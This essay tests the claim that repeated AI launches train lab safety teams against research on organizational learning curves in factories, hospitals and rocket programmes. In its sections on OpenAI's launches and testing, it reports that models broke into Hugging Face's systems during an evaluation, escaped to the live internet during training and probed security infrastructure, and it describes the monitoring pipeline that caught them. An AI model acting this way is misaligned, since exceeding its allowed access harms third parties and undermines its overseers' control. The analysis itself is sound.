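# Organizational learning curves and whether repeated launches build safety capability at AI labs

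## Learning curves and the claim that AI launches train safety teams

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of AI models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using experience with each one to prepare for the next. OpenAI is its most explicit advocate. It argues, in part, that frequent releases make a developer safer because the developer learns things from real use that it could not have worked out beforehand.

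In one version of this claim, an AI company's staff learn from its launches. Each launch, meaning the public release of a model or major feature, gives more practice to the people who test models, police misuse and respond when something goes wrong. If practice makes them better, a company with many launches should handle a dangerous model more safely than a company with few. Researchers have studied similar questions in other industries for ninety years, starting with aircraft factories. Many found a learning curve, in which cost, time or error per unit falls as an organization repeats a task, but the improvement shrinks with each repetition.

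### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI explained its reasons at greatest length in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post that drew public criticism in March 2025. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers can prepare only by rehearsing, so they should treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to deserve. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and it infers that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Deployment then "aids rather than opposes safety". The company also argues that frequent releases give society time to adapt and bring people the benefits sooner, but its safety argument rests mostly on learning. It cautions that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are useful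 but "not definitive" for future systems.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the case again a year later in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out, though not its only safety strategy. He focused on society, which he thinks has to deal with each level of capability in turn.

The closest statement to a claim about learning across launches is in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a post about preparing its flagship model GPT-6 Astra for release. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse "with each successive launch" since February.

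That sentence could refer to several kinds of learning. OpenAI could have learned facts about particular models. In one set of tests on the hardest tasks of a hacking evaluation, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to get at the surrounding security infrastructure 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Such facts are useful, but they lose much of their value once a different model replaces Sol and Astra.

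OpenAI could also have fixed a product without anyone there becoming more skilled. Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), compared with 59 percent for Sol. The public benefits from that fix in either case.

Or the organization itself could have improved, so that its staff, given an unfamiliar model, would now find dangerous behaviour sooner, miss less of it and contain it faster than they would have a year ago. This is a gain in safety capability, which is an organization's ability to find, prevent, contain and repair harm from its systems. Research on organizational learning is relevant to this kind of gain, but hardly relevant to facts about Sol or repairs to Astra.

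Some lessons do pass from one product to the next. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and reruns them against each new model, so a problem fixed in one product becomes a test for the next group of evaluators to use. This is an example of codification, which means writing lessons down as procedures, checklists, tests or tools that others can use. Codification is one of the main ways an organization retains what its members learned.

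OpenAI does not say outright in any of these three statements that launches train its teams. It comes closest in the 2025 post, where it writes that real use guides research for the next generation of safety "measures, systems, and practices", and practices are things people do. The claim about staff is therefore partly a reconstruction. It is a fair one, since a company that expects to learn from release presumably expects somebody to do the learning, but the record from February to September cannot establish it. Safeguards got stronger over several launches, but over the same months OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release and paused some training for two weeks after a serious failure, so it may have learned as much from the delays and the pause as from the launches.

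### Launch, internal use and testing

Staff work with a model long before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the company keeps the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, when it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely; and external deployment, when it has to guard against misuse and misalignment at scale. Only external deployment to the public is a launch. Employees using a model for their own work is internal use, and evaluations and training runs count as testing.

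OpenAI uses its terms more loosely when it argues for iterative deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) credited the strategy with lessons from a long-running model that only a limited group inside the company could use. The serious failure that led to the two-week pause happened during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In September, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. Neither event involved a launch, and both changed how OpenAI works or argues that it should work. By the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier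 run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which would be well before any release.

A company that can learn so much from sandboxes and its own employees needs a further reason to learn from the public. One reason is that employees do not usually try to run scams with the company's model, and a few hundred of them will not stumble on everything that millions of strangers will. This reason is narrower than "deployment teaches us about safety", and it applies more to learning about misuse than to learning about what a model does unprompted. It also leaves room for releasing in steps. Fortune's report on the 2025 post, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned staged deployment, in which, for example, a small group of internal testers tries a model before a larger set of users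 gets it.

### What the teams do

Companies divide safety work among teams differently, and OpenAI's posts on Astra describe duties more than departments. Those duties still fit fairly well into evaluation, trust and safety, and incident response.

Evaluators measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. Before OpenAI launched Astra, they had to decide whether the model met the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook on which capabilities require which safeguards. A model meets that threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on an exploit-writing benchmark, but the evaluators worried about contamination (the model might have seen the material in training), so they built a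 replacement from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. That kind of suspicion is plausibly a skill that people learn by practice.

Evaluation also starts before launch and continues after it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra came out, a new model now goes through an alignment evaluation before internal use, and the result can block that use. As the launch approaches, evaluators rerun old jailbreaks, try new ones and report the results in a system card, the public safety report that accompanies a release. After launch, they use records of what users did to create new tests. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult requests that users had sent to earlier models and on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

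Trust-and-safety staff decide who may use a model for what, and enforce those decisions. Before a launch, they set the rules and the tiers of access. For Astra, a small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and a wider programme for defenders was to follow. During the rollout, automated classifiers flag suspicious requests, and the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. Staff have to keep adjusting the thresholds because the filters that stop criminals also interrupt security engineers doing legitimate work. After release, staff do the slower work of reviewing past use to find organized abuse and cut it off.

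Incident responders handle the problems that everyone else misses. Before a launch they need working alerts, people on call and a tested way to pause a model or roll it back. During and after a launch, OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate newly found jailbreaks. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the model in training reached the internet in September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human responder began to review it three minutes later. After containing an incident, responders have to establish how it happened and make sure that the people who write the tests and set the controls learn what they found.

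Software does much of the safety monitoring. In OpenAI's system, probes first check a model's internal activity, other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and human responders get the alert near the end of the process. So a launch may exercise the software far more than it exercises the staff.

### Who defends the strategy and who disputes it

Altman defends repeated launches by arguing that the behaviour of advanced models will become harder to predict, so developers have to learn from the models' contact with the world. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees for now, provided the company takes proper precautions, because a company that keeps control of its model can test the prediction "this is harmless" while it can still switch the model off. He adds that the company must use what it learns partly to work out when to stop. He also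 warns of phase changes, where the precautions that worked for one model stop working for the next.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputes the company's account of GPT-2, a 2019 text generator whose full release OpenAI delayed for fear of misuse. In the 2025 post, OpenAI attributed that caution to its old belief in sudden jumps, and Altman has since called the worry misplaced. Nolan reports that Brundage, who took part in the decision, wrote on X that OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which is iterative deployment. He fears that the newer account sets a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's staff could conclude that the caution was needless or that it had few drawbacks, and they can't determine which is right from the outcome, since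 no great harm occurred.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, but he doubted OpenAI's models would meet that condition. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, said gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully mitigated them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, called the strategy an excuse for skipping proper sandbox tests.

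David Robinson, the critic with the most launch experience, resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay in the Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarizes his argument that a company that strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge in effect guarantees failures. He wants AI companies to borrow expertise from nuclear engineering and aviation, which learned hard lessons long ago. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he writes that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. OpenAI replied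 that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Robinson's account is some evidence against the learning claim, because if launches reliably trained safety staff, someone who had worked on a dozen of them should be well placed to confirm it. But it is one person's judgement, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. It is also possible that individuals learned a great deal while the pace kept the organization from using what they learned. Trager's objection is the most useful one to test, because Trager identifies the conditions under which learning should fail, and factories have operated under those conditions many times.

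### Wright's curve

In a 1936 study, the American engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour, materials and overhead needed to build each aircraft declined in a regular pattern as a manufacturer's total output grew. In *Learning and Forgetting*, a later study of aircraft production, Benkard credits Wright's estimates with establishing the "20 percent learning curve" among engineers. On this curve, the inputs required to build one more aircraft fall by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles. That percentage is called the learning rate.

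The formula is short:

cost of unit n = a × n^b, with b = log2(1 − learning rate)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and n counts units from the start of production. Cost falls as n grows because the exponent b is negative. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^b. A learning rate of 20 percent means that each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so 2^b = 0.8 and b is about −0.32.

If the first unit costs 100, the curve gives the following.

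| Unit | Cost | Saving compared with the unit just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 80 | 20% |
| 4 | 64 | 9% |
| 8 | 51 | 4% |
| 11 | 46 | 3% |
| 101 | 23 | 0.3% |

The 20 percent saving comes with each doubling of cumulative output, and each doubling takes twice as many units as the one before. The second unit therefore costs 20 percent less than the first, but the eleventh costs only about 3 percent less than the tenth. Unit cost falls to half its starting level between the eighth and ninth units, and to a quarter at around the seventy-fourth.

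Real factories follow the curve fairly well for a while. Benkard obtained Lockheed's records for the L-1011 TriStar. The company built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. A 20 percent curve predicts a little over a fifth, so Lockheed was learning slightly faster than Wright's rule. Then the hours per aircraft rose again, which is impossible under the formula because n can only grow. Benkard attributes the rise partly to experience fading. On that explanation, a better formula would replace n with a discounted experience stock, in which older repetitions count for less.

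The rate also isn't always 20 percent. The economist Armen Alchian fitted curves to 22 types of American military aircraft from the Second World War and found that the rate differed by type. Other researchers have documented learning in semiconductors, shipbuilding, chemical processing and nuclear power plants. Benkard distinguishes two kinds of learning. In capital-intensive industries, engineers keep making small changes to the process, while in labour-intensive ones such as aircraft, workers get better at their tasks by repeating them. Safety work at an AI company looks like a mixture, since engineers tune classifiers and automated attacks, and people have to practise making judgements. Benkard notes that the kind of learning may affect how long it lasts and how well it transfers.

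### From hours to harm, and from hundreds of units to a dozen

Most learning curves measure cost or labour. Lockheed's records count hours of work, from fabricating parts to flight tests, but not faults in the finished aircraft. A safety team could move down such a curve by finishing each system card in fewer hours than the last, yet miss as many dangers as before, or more if it saved time by looking less. To support the claim about launches, the evidence has to show that repetition reduces errors or harm. This is harder to measure than labour, because a manufacturer knows how many hours went into every aircraft, while an AI company knows only about the failures that somebody noticed. If nobody notices a failure after a launch, the reason can be good safety work, good luck or a model that was never dangerous.

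The other difficulty is that AI labs have had few launches to learn from. Lockheed built 250 L-1011s and lost several billion dollars on the programme. Boeing had sold roughly a thousand 747s by the 1990s, and factories that make smaller products make many thousands. Robinson counted 12 frontier launches in three and a half years. Suppose, generously, that safety work follows Wright's curve, that the curve applies to harm as well as labour hours, and that every launch is the same task. Twelve launches would then reduce the error rate to about 45 percent of its starting level, which is a real gain, and the thirteenth would reduce it by about another 2.5 percent. Reaching a quarter of the starting level would take about 74 launches, or more than twenty years at the pace Robinson counted. If successive models differ as much as Trager suspects, even these estimates are too optimistic, because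 each launch is partly a new task.

A lab accumulates practice much faster if each task counts, rather than each launch. One release may give evaluators hundreds of attempted jailbreaks to examine and trust-and-safety staff thousands of flagged accounts, and those people may get much better at reading suspicious transcripts. That doesn't mean their company has improved as much at releasing a model that can break into well-protected systems, which OpenAI, by its own classification, had never done before Astra.

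## What turns repetition into improvement

Wright's 20 percent is one value from a wide range, and the task alone doesn't determine how fast an organization learns. In 1984 two management researchers, Dutton and Thomas, reviewed more than 200 studies of learning curves. They found that learning rates varied widely between industries and also within the same or similar processes and products, according to *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013).

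Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reports progress ratios from a sample of over 100 studies that Dutton and Thomas graphed. A progress ratio is the percentage of the original unit cost that remains after cumulative output doubles, so Wright's curve has a ratio of 80 percent. The ratios ranged from 55 to 108 percent. At 108 percent, an organization gets worse with practice, as its unit costs rise by 8 percent with every doubling.

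Suppose three companies each repeat a task twelve times, the number of frontier launches Robinson counted at OpenAI. If the first company has a ratio of 55 percent, its twelfth repetition costs 12 percent of what its first did. The cost is 45 percent for the second company, with a ratio of 80 percent, and 132 percent for the third, with a ratio of 108 percent. Three more repetitions would only lower the second company's cost from 45 percent to 42. If it had instead lowered its ratio to 70 percent, its cost would have fallen to 28 percent by the twelfth repetition.

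Lapré criticizes most learning-curve models for treating the learning rate as a given, which leaves managers no way to learn faster except by producing more. He thinks managers are responsible for the rate itself. Following Roger Bohn, he breaks learning into steps: experience and deliberate effort give people better knowledge, the knowledge persuades them to change what they do, and the change improves cost or quality. An organization can fail at any of these steps, and as of 2011 no single study had measured them all.

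### The car plant

The most obvious channel is individual practice, where people get better at a job by doing it. In a 1965 study, Levy found that prior experience and training explained some of the differences in how fast individual workers learned. If individual practice were the main channel, most of a factory's skill would lie with its current workers, and a new crew would have to learn the job from the beginning.

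Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed production data from a major carmaker's assembly plant to track defects through hundreds of separate processes. Defects per car fell by about 70 percent in roughly the first eight weeks of production, and more slowly after that. When the plant later added a second shift, the new crew had far less practice, but its defect rate began close to the level the first shift had reached by then, much lower than where the first shift had started.

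Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers were an important conduit for the knowledge but did not retain most of it. For example, a worker might notice that a part keeps going in crooked, and an engineer might then change the fixture that holds it. The next worker at that station benefits without knowing there was a problem. The researchers say their result is consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity.

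This is good evidence that an organization can retain knowledge its current staff never learned. It is also more relevant to AI safety than Lockheed's labour hours are, because it concerns errors. But it calls for caution, because the second crew may have learned some of its skill from the first, which would make people more important than the defect rates suggest. An assembly line also divides work into small, fixed tasks, and the solution to such a task is easier to build into a fixture than an investigator's judgement is.

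The plant's knowledge was also not entirely secure. It introduced three variants of the car in succession, and Egelman and colleagues report that defects in the first variant rose while the plant was increasing production of the second. The third variant did not affect the second in the same way. The plant may have learned how to introduce variants, but two introductions are very little evidence.

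### Sixteen hospitals and one operation

Coordination is harder to build into equipment. *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning* (Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson, 2001) studied coordination in cardiac surgery departments that were adopting the same minimally invasive heart operation. Surgical teams already had precise routines for conventional heart surgery, but the new operation gave the non-surgeons more to do. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000), which draws on 165 interviews at 16 hospitals, describes the old routines as a barrier because teams had to relearn how to work together.

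Pisano and colleagues' study of 660 patients at 16 hospitals comes close to holding everything but the organization constant. The researchers chose teams with excellent reputations, and every team completed the same three-day training before its first case. They then modelled how the length of the operation changed as each hospital did more cases.

Procedure time tended to fall with experience, but the rate of improvement differed significantly between hospitals. INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a summary from the society that published the study, gives adjusted estimates of 143 minutes for the fastest hospital and 305 for the slowest at the fortieth case. By the fiftieth, the estimate for the fastest had fallen to 132 minutes, against an average of 220.

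The hospital that became the fastest was slower than average for its first seven cases. It was a community hospital that did 1,200 cardiac operations a year. The surgeon who introduced the procedure picked people who had worked together before and were good at working in a group. The team began talking across departments before the first operation. The people who had attended the training did the first 15 cases together before the surgeon allowed any change in the team.

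One of the slowest learners was a nationally renowned academic medical centre. It chose team members mostly by who was available, and a nurse said there were no real teams, only whoever the hospital assigned that day. Only three of the four people who had trained were present for the first case, and the team held no meetings to discuss cases beforehand. The surgeon avoided repetition, saying "I try to do something new on every case."

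Lapré lists five differences between the two hospitals that the researchers examined in depth: formal procedures for adopting new technology, communication across functions, stability of the team and the process, debriefing after cases, and coaching by the surgeon. *Disrupted Routines*, the companion study of the 16 hospitals by Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, describes a sequence in which teams enrolled members, prepared, tried the procedure and reflected on how it had gone. Much of that work happens outside the operating room, so a count of operations would not measure it.

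The evidence that hospitals learned at different rates is stronger than the evidence about why. The rates come from a statistical comparison of all 16 hospitals, but the five differences come from only two. Two cases can't show which of the five affected the rate of learning, especially since a team that is good at one is probably good at several. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that the skill belonged to the surgeon alone, and it fits other research showing that surgeons who operate at several hospitals carry little of their improvement from one to another.

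Pisano and colleagues also measured the length of operations rather than harm to patients, though they argue that shorter operations are better for patients. Lapré cites later work by several of the same researchers, also on a sample of 16 hospitals, that found a trade-off between learning to be efficient and learning to use a technology in new ways. A team that practises one thing intensively may get worse at something else. That would be a serious problem for a lab that has to look for new kinds of danger in each model.

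### Procedures, tools and the study of problems

Organizations also improve by changing their procedures and tools, which usually takes deliberate effort. In the same 1965 study, Levy distinguished between learning from operating experience alone and learning from deliberate efforts to improve a process. Quality projects, engineering and training are examples of deliberate efforts.

Without such efforts, people can solve the same problem over and over. In a study that Lapré describes, Tucker and colleagues observed nurses dealing with 120 problems. In 92 percent of cases, the nurses fixed the immediate problem and ignored its possible root causes. They did this because they had pressing work to finish, they felt good about coping on their own, and some were reluctant to take up a doctor's time. Over the years, a nurse can become very good at workarounds while the hospital keeps having the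 same problems.

Studying problems doesn't guarantee improvement either. At a factory making tire cord (the reinforcement inside tires), researchers examined 62 quality projects over a decade. They judged whether each one produced know-why (an understanding of cause and effect) and whether it produced know-how (a tested way of acting on that understanding). Projects that produced both sped up the plant's reduction in waste, while projects that produced only know-why slowed it. Many of the know-why-only projects came from experts in central research who had a theory but had not developed it far enough for full-scale production.

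The plant got the useful mix most reliably from a "model line", a production line run as a laboratory. The company then tried to copy the idea in other plants, with disappointing results. According to Lapré, the copies lacked management support and lacked people with varied enough knowledge to solve problems that crossed departments. The written description of the model line had evidently left out some of what made it work.

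The effects of engineering and training are similarly uneven. In one of the two production departments Adler and Clark studied, engineering activity raised productivity and training disrupted it, while the other department showed the reverse. One explanation is that engineering changes tend to help when staff make them because a product is hard to build, but can disrupt production when staff make them to improve the product's performance.

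### Which kind of learning has better evidence

There is far more evidence for learning by doing, at least as a pattern. *Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes* (Argote, Lee and Park, 2021) still treats improvement with experience as the typical result across many industries.

The pattern doesn't establish whether repetition caused the improvement. A company that makes more of something usually also spends more on engineers, training and inspection. Sinclair and colleagues studied a large specialty chemicals producer and concluded that research and development projects were the real source of its lower costs. High past output suggested that future output would also be high, which made the projects worth funding. An AI lab could show the same pattern if frequent launches brought in money for a larger safety team, which then improved safeguards through work that had little to do with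 the launches.

Researchers have measured deliberate learning directly in far fewer studies, often in a single plant, and with mixed results. But several of these studies analyzed deliberate learning and experience together, and deliberate learning often explained improvement that experience did not. Hatch and Mowery's study of semiconductor manufacturing is the most relevant to frontier models. When a production process was new, yields (the share of usable chips) improved with the amount of engineering done on it. Production volume began to matter only once the process had matured. Introducing a new process also disrupted learning on the old ones.

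There is also some evidence on harm. Nembhard and colleagues measured deaths, which most learning-curve studies do not, among 1,061 infants in 23 neonatal intensive care units. Death rates were significantly lower in units whose staff did more to understand both how a new practice worked and why. In related work on the same 23 units, staff did more of this learning where they felt safe to speak up. The researchers compared units at a single time, so staff in better units may simply have both done more of this learning and felt safer speaking up.

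On balance, deliberate learning is more likely than repetition alone to cause improvement, especially when the task is new, though the evidence is thin. Repetition alone has been the better predictor of improvement.

One finding about experience does favour public release. Only two studies have compared different ways of measuring experience, one on bomber production and one on tire cord. In both, the highest output a plant had reached so far predicted improvement better than total output or time elapsed. This is probably because staff learn when a larger scale forces them to solve new problems, as it does when a lab releases a model to the public.

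### The same channels in an AI lab

In a lab, individual practice would produce an experienced duty officer. When OpenAI's model in training reached the internet in September, whoever reviewed the alert had to decide what it meant and how far the problem might have spread. An officer who has handled several real incidents will probably decide better, but the company has that judgement only while the officer works there and is on call.

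Coordination would show when an evaluator discovers, late in the preparation for a launch, that a model can do something dangerous. If she has worked with the classifier engineers before, she knows whom to call, and they know how seriously to take her. A lab that staffs each launch with whoever is free resembles the academic medical centre, however good its individual employees are.

A playbook records changed procedures, such as who may pause a model, which logs to preserve and whom to notify. It can outlast the people who wrote it. Research on corporate acquisitions also suggests that codification can help where experience alone does not. But the tire-cord company's failed copies are a reason not to expect too much from a document by itself.

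A classifier is the nearest equivalent of a better fixture on an assembly line. If engineers retrain it on the scams that appeared after one launch, an employee who joins the next week gets the full benefit on her first day. But the classifier may do little against a scam that looks different.

A test suite can preserve the results of deliberate study. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks, for example, but a new model may refuse every saved prompt and still fall for a variation. The suite is more valuable if testers worked out why the prompts succeeded before adding them, because they can then write new tests for future models.

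A launch gives a lab jailbreaks, flagged accounts and alerts to learn from, but how much the lab learns depends on the work done afterwards. A reviewer who bans an abusive account and takes the next one from the queue has done something useful and gained some practice, but a colleague who meets the same trick a month later is no better prepared. For the lab to improve, someone needs the time to find out why the trick worked and the authority to change the classifier or the playbook, and then has to check that the change works in real use. The same is true of a failure in testing or internal use.

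## Learning from failures and from successes in rocket launches and surgery

People are more likely to investigate when something goes wrong. If improvement depends on investigation, an organization should learn more from its failures than from its successes, and a lab whose launches have all gone smoothly may have learned less than one would expect from the number of launches. Management researchers have tested this idea on rockets and heart operations, with conflicting results. Two researchers later showed that a common statistical method in this field can produce the appearance of learning where there is none.

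### Orbital rockets

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, asked whether organizations that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit learn more from failed attempts or from successful ones. The industry suits the question because a launch usually succeeds or fails in public and is so expensive that everyone involved badly wants it to work. According to Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate Failure Part 1* (2012), a blog post about the study, the sample covered 4,663 attempts by 36 organizations in nine countries, from Sputnik 1 in October 1957 to March 2004. The post gives 443 failures, while *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in the magazine strategy+business, gives 426. By either count, a little over 9 percent of attempts failed.

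The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the probability that a rocket would fail depended on separate running totals of the organization's earlier successes and failures. Each total was an experience stock, meaning that the model let older experience count for less. If organizations learned equally from successes and failures, one more of either should lower the probability of failure by about the same amount.

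Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, while past successes helped much less. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) quotes the researchers as finding little "significant organizational learning from success", though they said it might occur in other settings.

Knowledge from failures also lasted longer. According to strategy+business, organizations still had 89 percent of it a year later, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, knowledge from failures would take nearly six years to fall by half, compared with under eight months for knowledge from successes.

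Organizations also learned more from big failures than from small ones, and they learned little from small failures or near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not).

Desai illustrates the point with two American space shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its rocket boosters. The mission carried on, and NASA classed it as a success and made only a minimal investigation. The following year much the same fault occurred during the launch of Columbia, and NASA lost the shuttle and its crew of seven. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

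A lesson from a disaster can fade even after an organization codifies it. According to The Space Review, a simple wiring problem destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986. Special teams then inspected the wiring of existing boosters, engineers tested insulation, and the industry developed tools and procedures to prevent damage before launch. Twelve years later, the same type of problem destroyed another rocket. This is compatible with Madsen and Desai's estimate that an organization keeps 89 percent of a lesson each year, which would leave about a quarter of it after twelve years.

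### Heart surgeons

Individual surgeons seem to follow a different pattern. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied bypass surgery performed without stopping the heart. Its data covered 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from October 1999, soon after the technique came into use, to September 2009. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3 percent of cases.

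The researchers calculated four running totals for each surgeon: her own successes, her own failures, and the successes and failures of the other heart surgeons at her hospital. They adjusted for how ill the patients were, for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and for changes over time that affected everyone. Their main estimates, converted into odds, are as follows.

| One more case of this kind | Odds that the surgeon's next patient dies | Statistical significance |
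|---|---|---|
| Own failure | 19% higher | 5% level |
| Own success | 0.7% lower | 5% level |
| Colleague's failure | 3.5% lower | 10% level only |
| Colleague's success | No detectable change | None |

A single success has a small effect, but successes are far more common than deaths, so their effects add up. Surgeons with one standard deviation more successes of their own had outcomes 46 percent better, while those with one standard deviation more failures had outcomes 76 percent worse. When KC and colleagues counted all operations regardless of outcome, one standard deviation more experience improved results by about 17 percent, although that estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level.

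"Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure" explains the pattern with attribution theory, from psychology. People tend to credit their own successes to skill and blame their own failures on circumstances, but they judge others the opposite way. A surgeon whose patient dies may decide that the patient was too ill to save, while a colleague may decide that the surgeon made a mistake and take care not to repeat it.

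Surgeons seemed to learn more from their own failures once they had enough successes. But the estimates imply that an additional death stopped predicting worse results only after about 275 successful operations, and the surgeons in the study averaged about 92 operations each. Failures at other hospitals made no significant difference, so anything surgeons learned from other people's failures came from within their own hospitals.

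Another possible explanation is that a surgeon who builds a reputation for difficult cases gets sicker patients over time, so more of them die regardless of what she has learned. KC and colleagues found no correlation between a surgeon's past failures and the recorded risks of later patients, but they acknowledge that the records may miss some risks. They also couldn't observe what surgeons knew about one another's operations.

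The surgeons' results don't necessarily contradict the findings on rockets, because people and organizations can learn differently from the same event. KC and colleagues speculate that rocket organizations may have fired the managers responsible for failures and kept colleagues who had learned by watching. A bigger failure would make firing more likely, which might explain why rocket organizations learned more from bigger failures, contrary to an older theory that organizations learn best from small losses. In the University of Colorado Denver release, however, Desai warns managers against firing people or replacing the workforce when the organization could treat the failure as a chance to learn.

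### How a regression finds learning in random data

Both studies put counts of past successes and past failures in the same model to help explain the next outcome. Bennett and Snyder (2017) argue in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that this method is faulty.

Statistical studies usually found that organizations learn from failure, but researchers who watched people at work usually found that organizations don't, as with the nurses who relied on workarounds. Executives told the management scholar Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of failures in their organizations deserved blame, but that people treated 70 to 90 percent as though they did. If so, employees have good reason to hide failures, and organizations would be unlikely to learn much from them. Bennett and Snyder suspected that the statistical methods partly explained why the two kinds of research disagreed.

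The standard model looks like this:

chance of failure = a + b × (earlier successes) + c × (earlier failures)

If c is negative, researchers conclude that the organization learns from failure. An organization could fail on every fourth attempt and never get better or worse.

| Attempt | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
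| 3 | 2 | 0 | Success |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Success |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Failure |

Attempts 1 to 4 have zero earlier failures. The organization succeeds three times and then fails. The run has to end in a failure, because only a failure changes the count of earlier failures and begins a new run. A line fitted through these four points must therefore slope upward, and the chance of failure appears to rise by 30 percentage points with each earlier success. Attempts 5 to 8 have the same pattern and slope.

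But the organization fails no more often in the second run than in the first, despite having more earlier successes. The only other variable that has changed is the number of earlier failures, so the model cancels the apparent rise by estimating that one earlier failure lowers the chance of another by 90 percentage points. A researcher would conclude that this organization grows careless with success and learns a great deal from failure, even though its performance never changed.

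The argument holds even when failures arrive at random intervals, because every attempt in a run is a success until the last one, which is a failure. The final run may contain only successes, in which case its slope is zero. The slope for the whole data set is a weighted average of the slopes within the runs, so it has to be positive. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect.

They demonstrated this on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. The sample they work through contains six failures. When they included only past successes in the model, the estimated effect was correctly almost zero. When they added past failures, each one appeared to lower the chance of failure by 3.1 percentage points, three times the true chance of failing. That result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

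A second problem makes that significance misleading. A running total of random outcomes tends to drift because every outcome stays in the total, and the usual significance test assumes no such drift. In data without any learning, the test should give a false positive about 5 percent of the time, but in the simulations it did so closer to half the time. Bennett and Snyder compare using the test this way to checking whether water is boiling by looking up a Fahrenheit reading on a Celsius chart.

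False results were about as strong in simulated samples of ten million attempts as in small ones, and they also appeared when failures were much more common than 1 percent. So a sample of several thousand rockets with a failure rate of about 9 percent could still produce false results.

### Liver transplants

Bennett and Snyder propose counting only the failures among the last few attempts. A total over a fixed number of attempts can't keep drifting, and leaving out successes removes the induced slope. They tested this method on random data, which contain no learning, and found none. Then they simulated an organization whose chance of failure fell by one percentage point for each failure in its last five attempts, and the method recovered the correct figure on average.

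They next applied both methods to records of 111,719 real liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. They counted a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day, which happened in about 1 percent of cases.

The standard method gave strong evidence of learning from failure in data on 41,704 transplants at the 99 centres that had started in 1989 or later. When the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones and reran the analysis, the apparent benefit of past failures about doubled.

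With the better method, the evidence for learning disappeared. If a centre's previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly 70 percent on a small baseline, with a wide margin of error. Earlier deaths among the last ten transplants generally showed no association with the current patient's outcome. A death in the previous operation also had no significant association with whether the current patient died within a month or a year.

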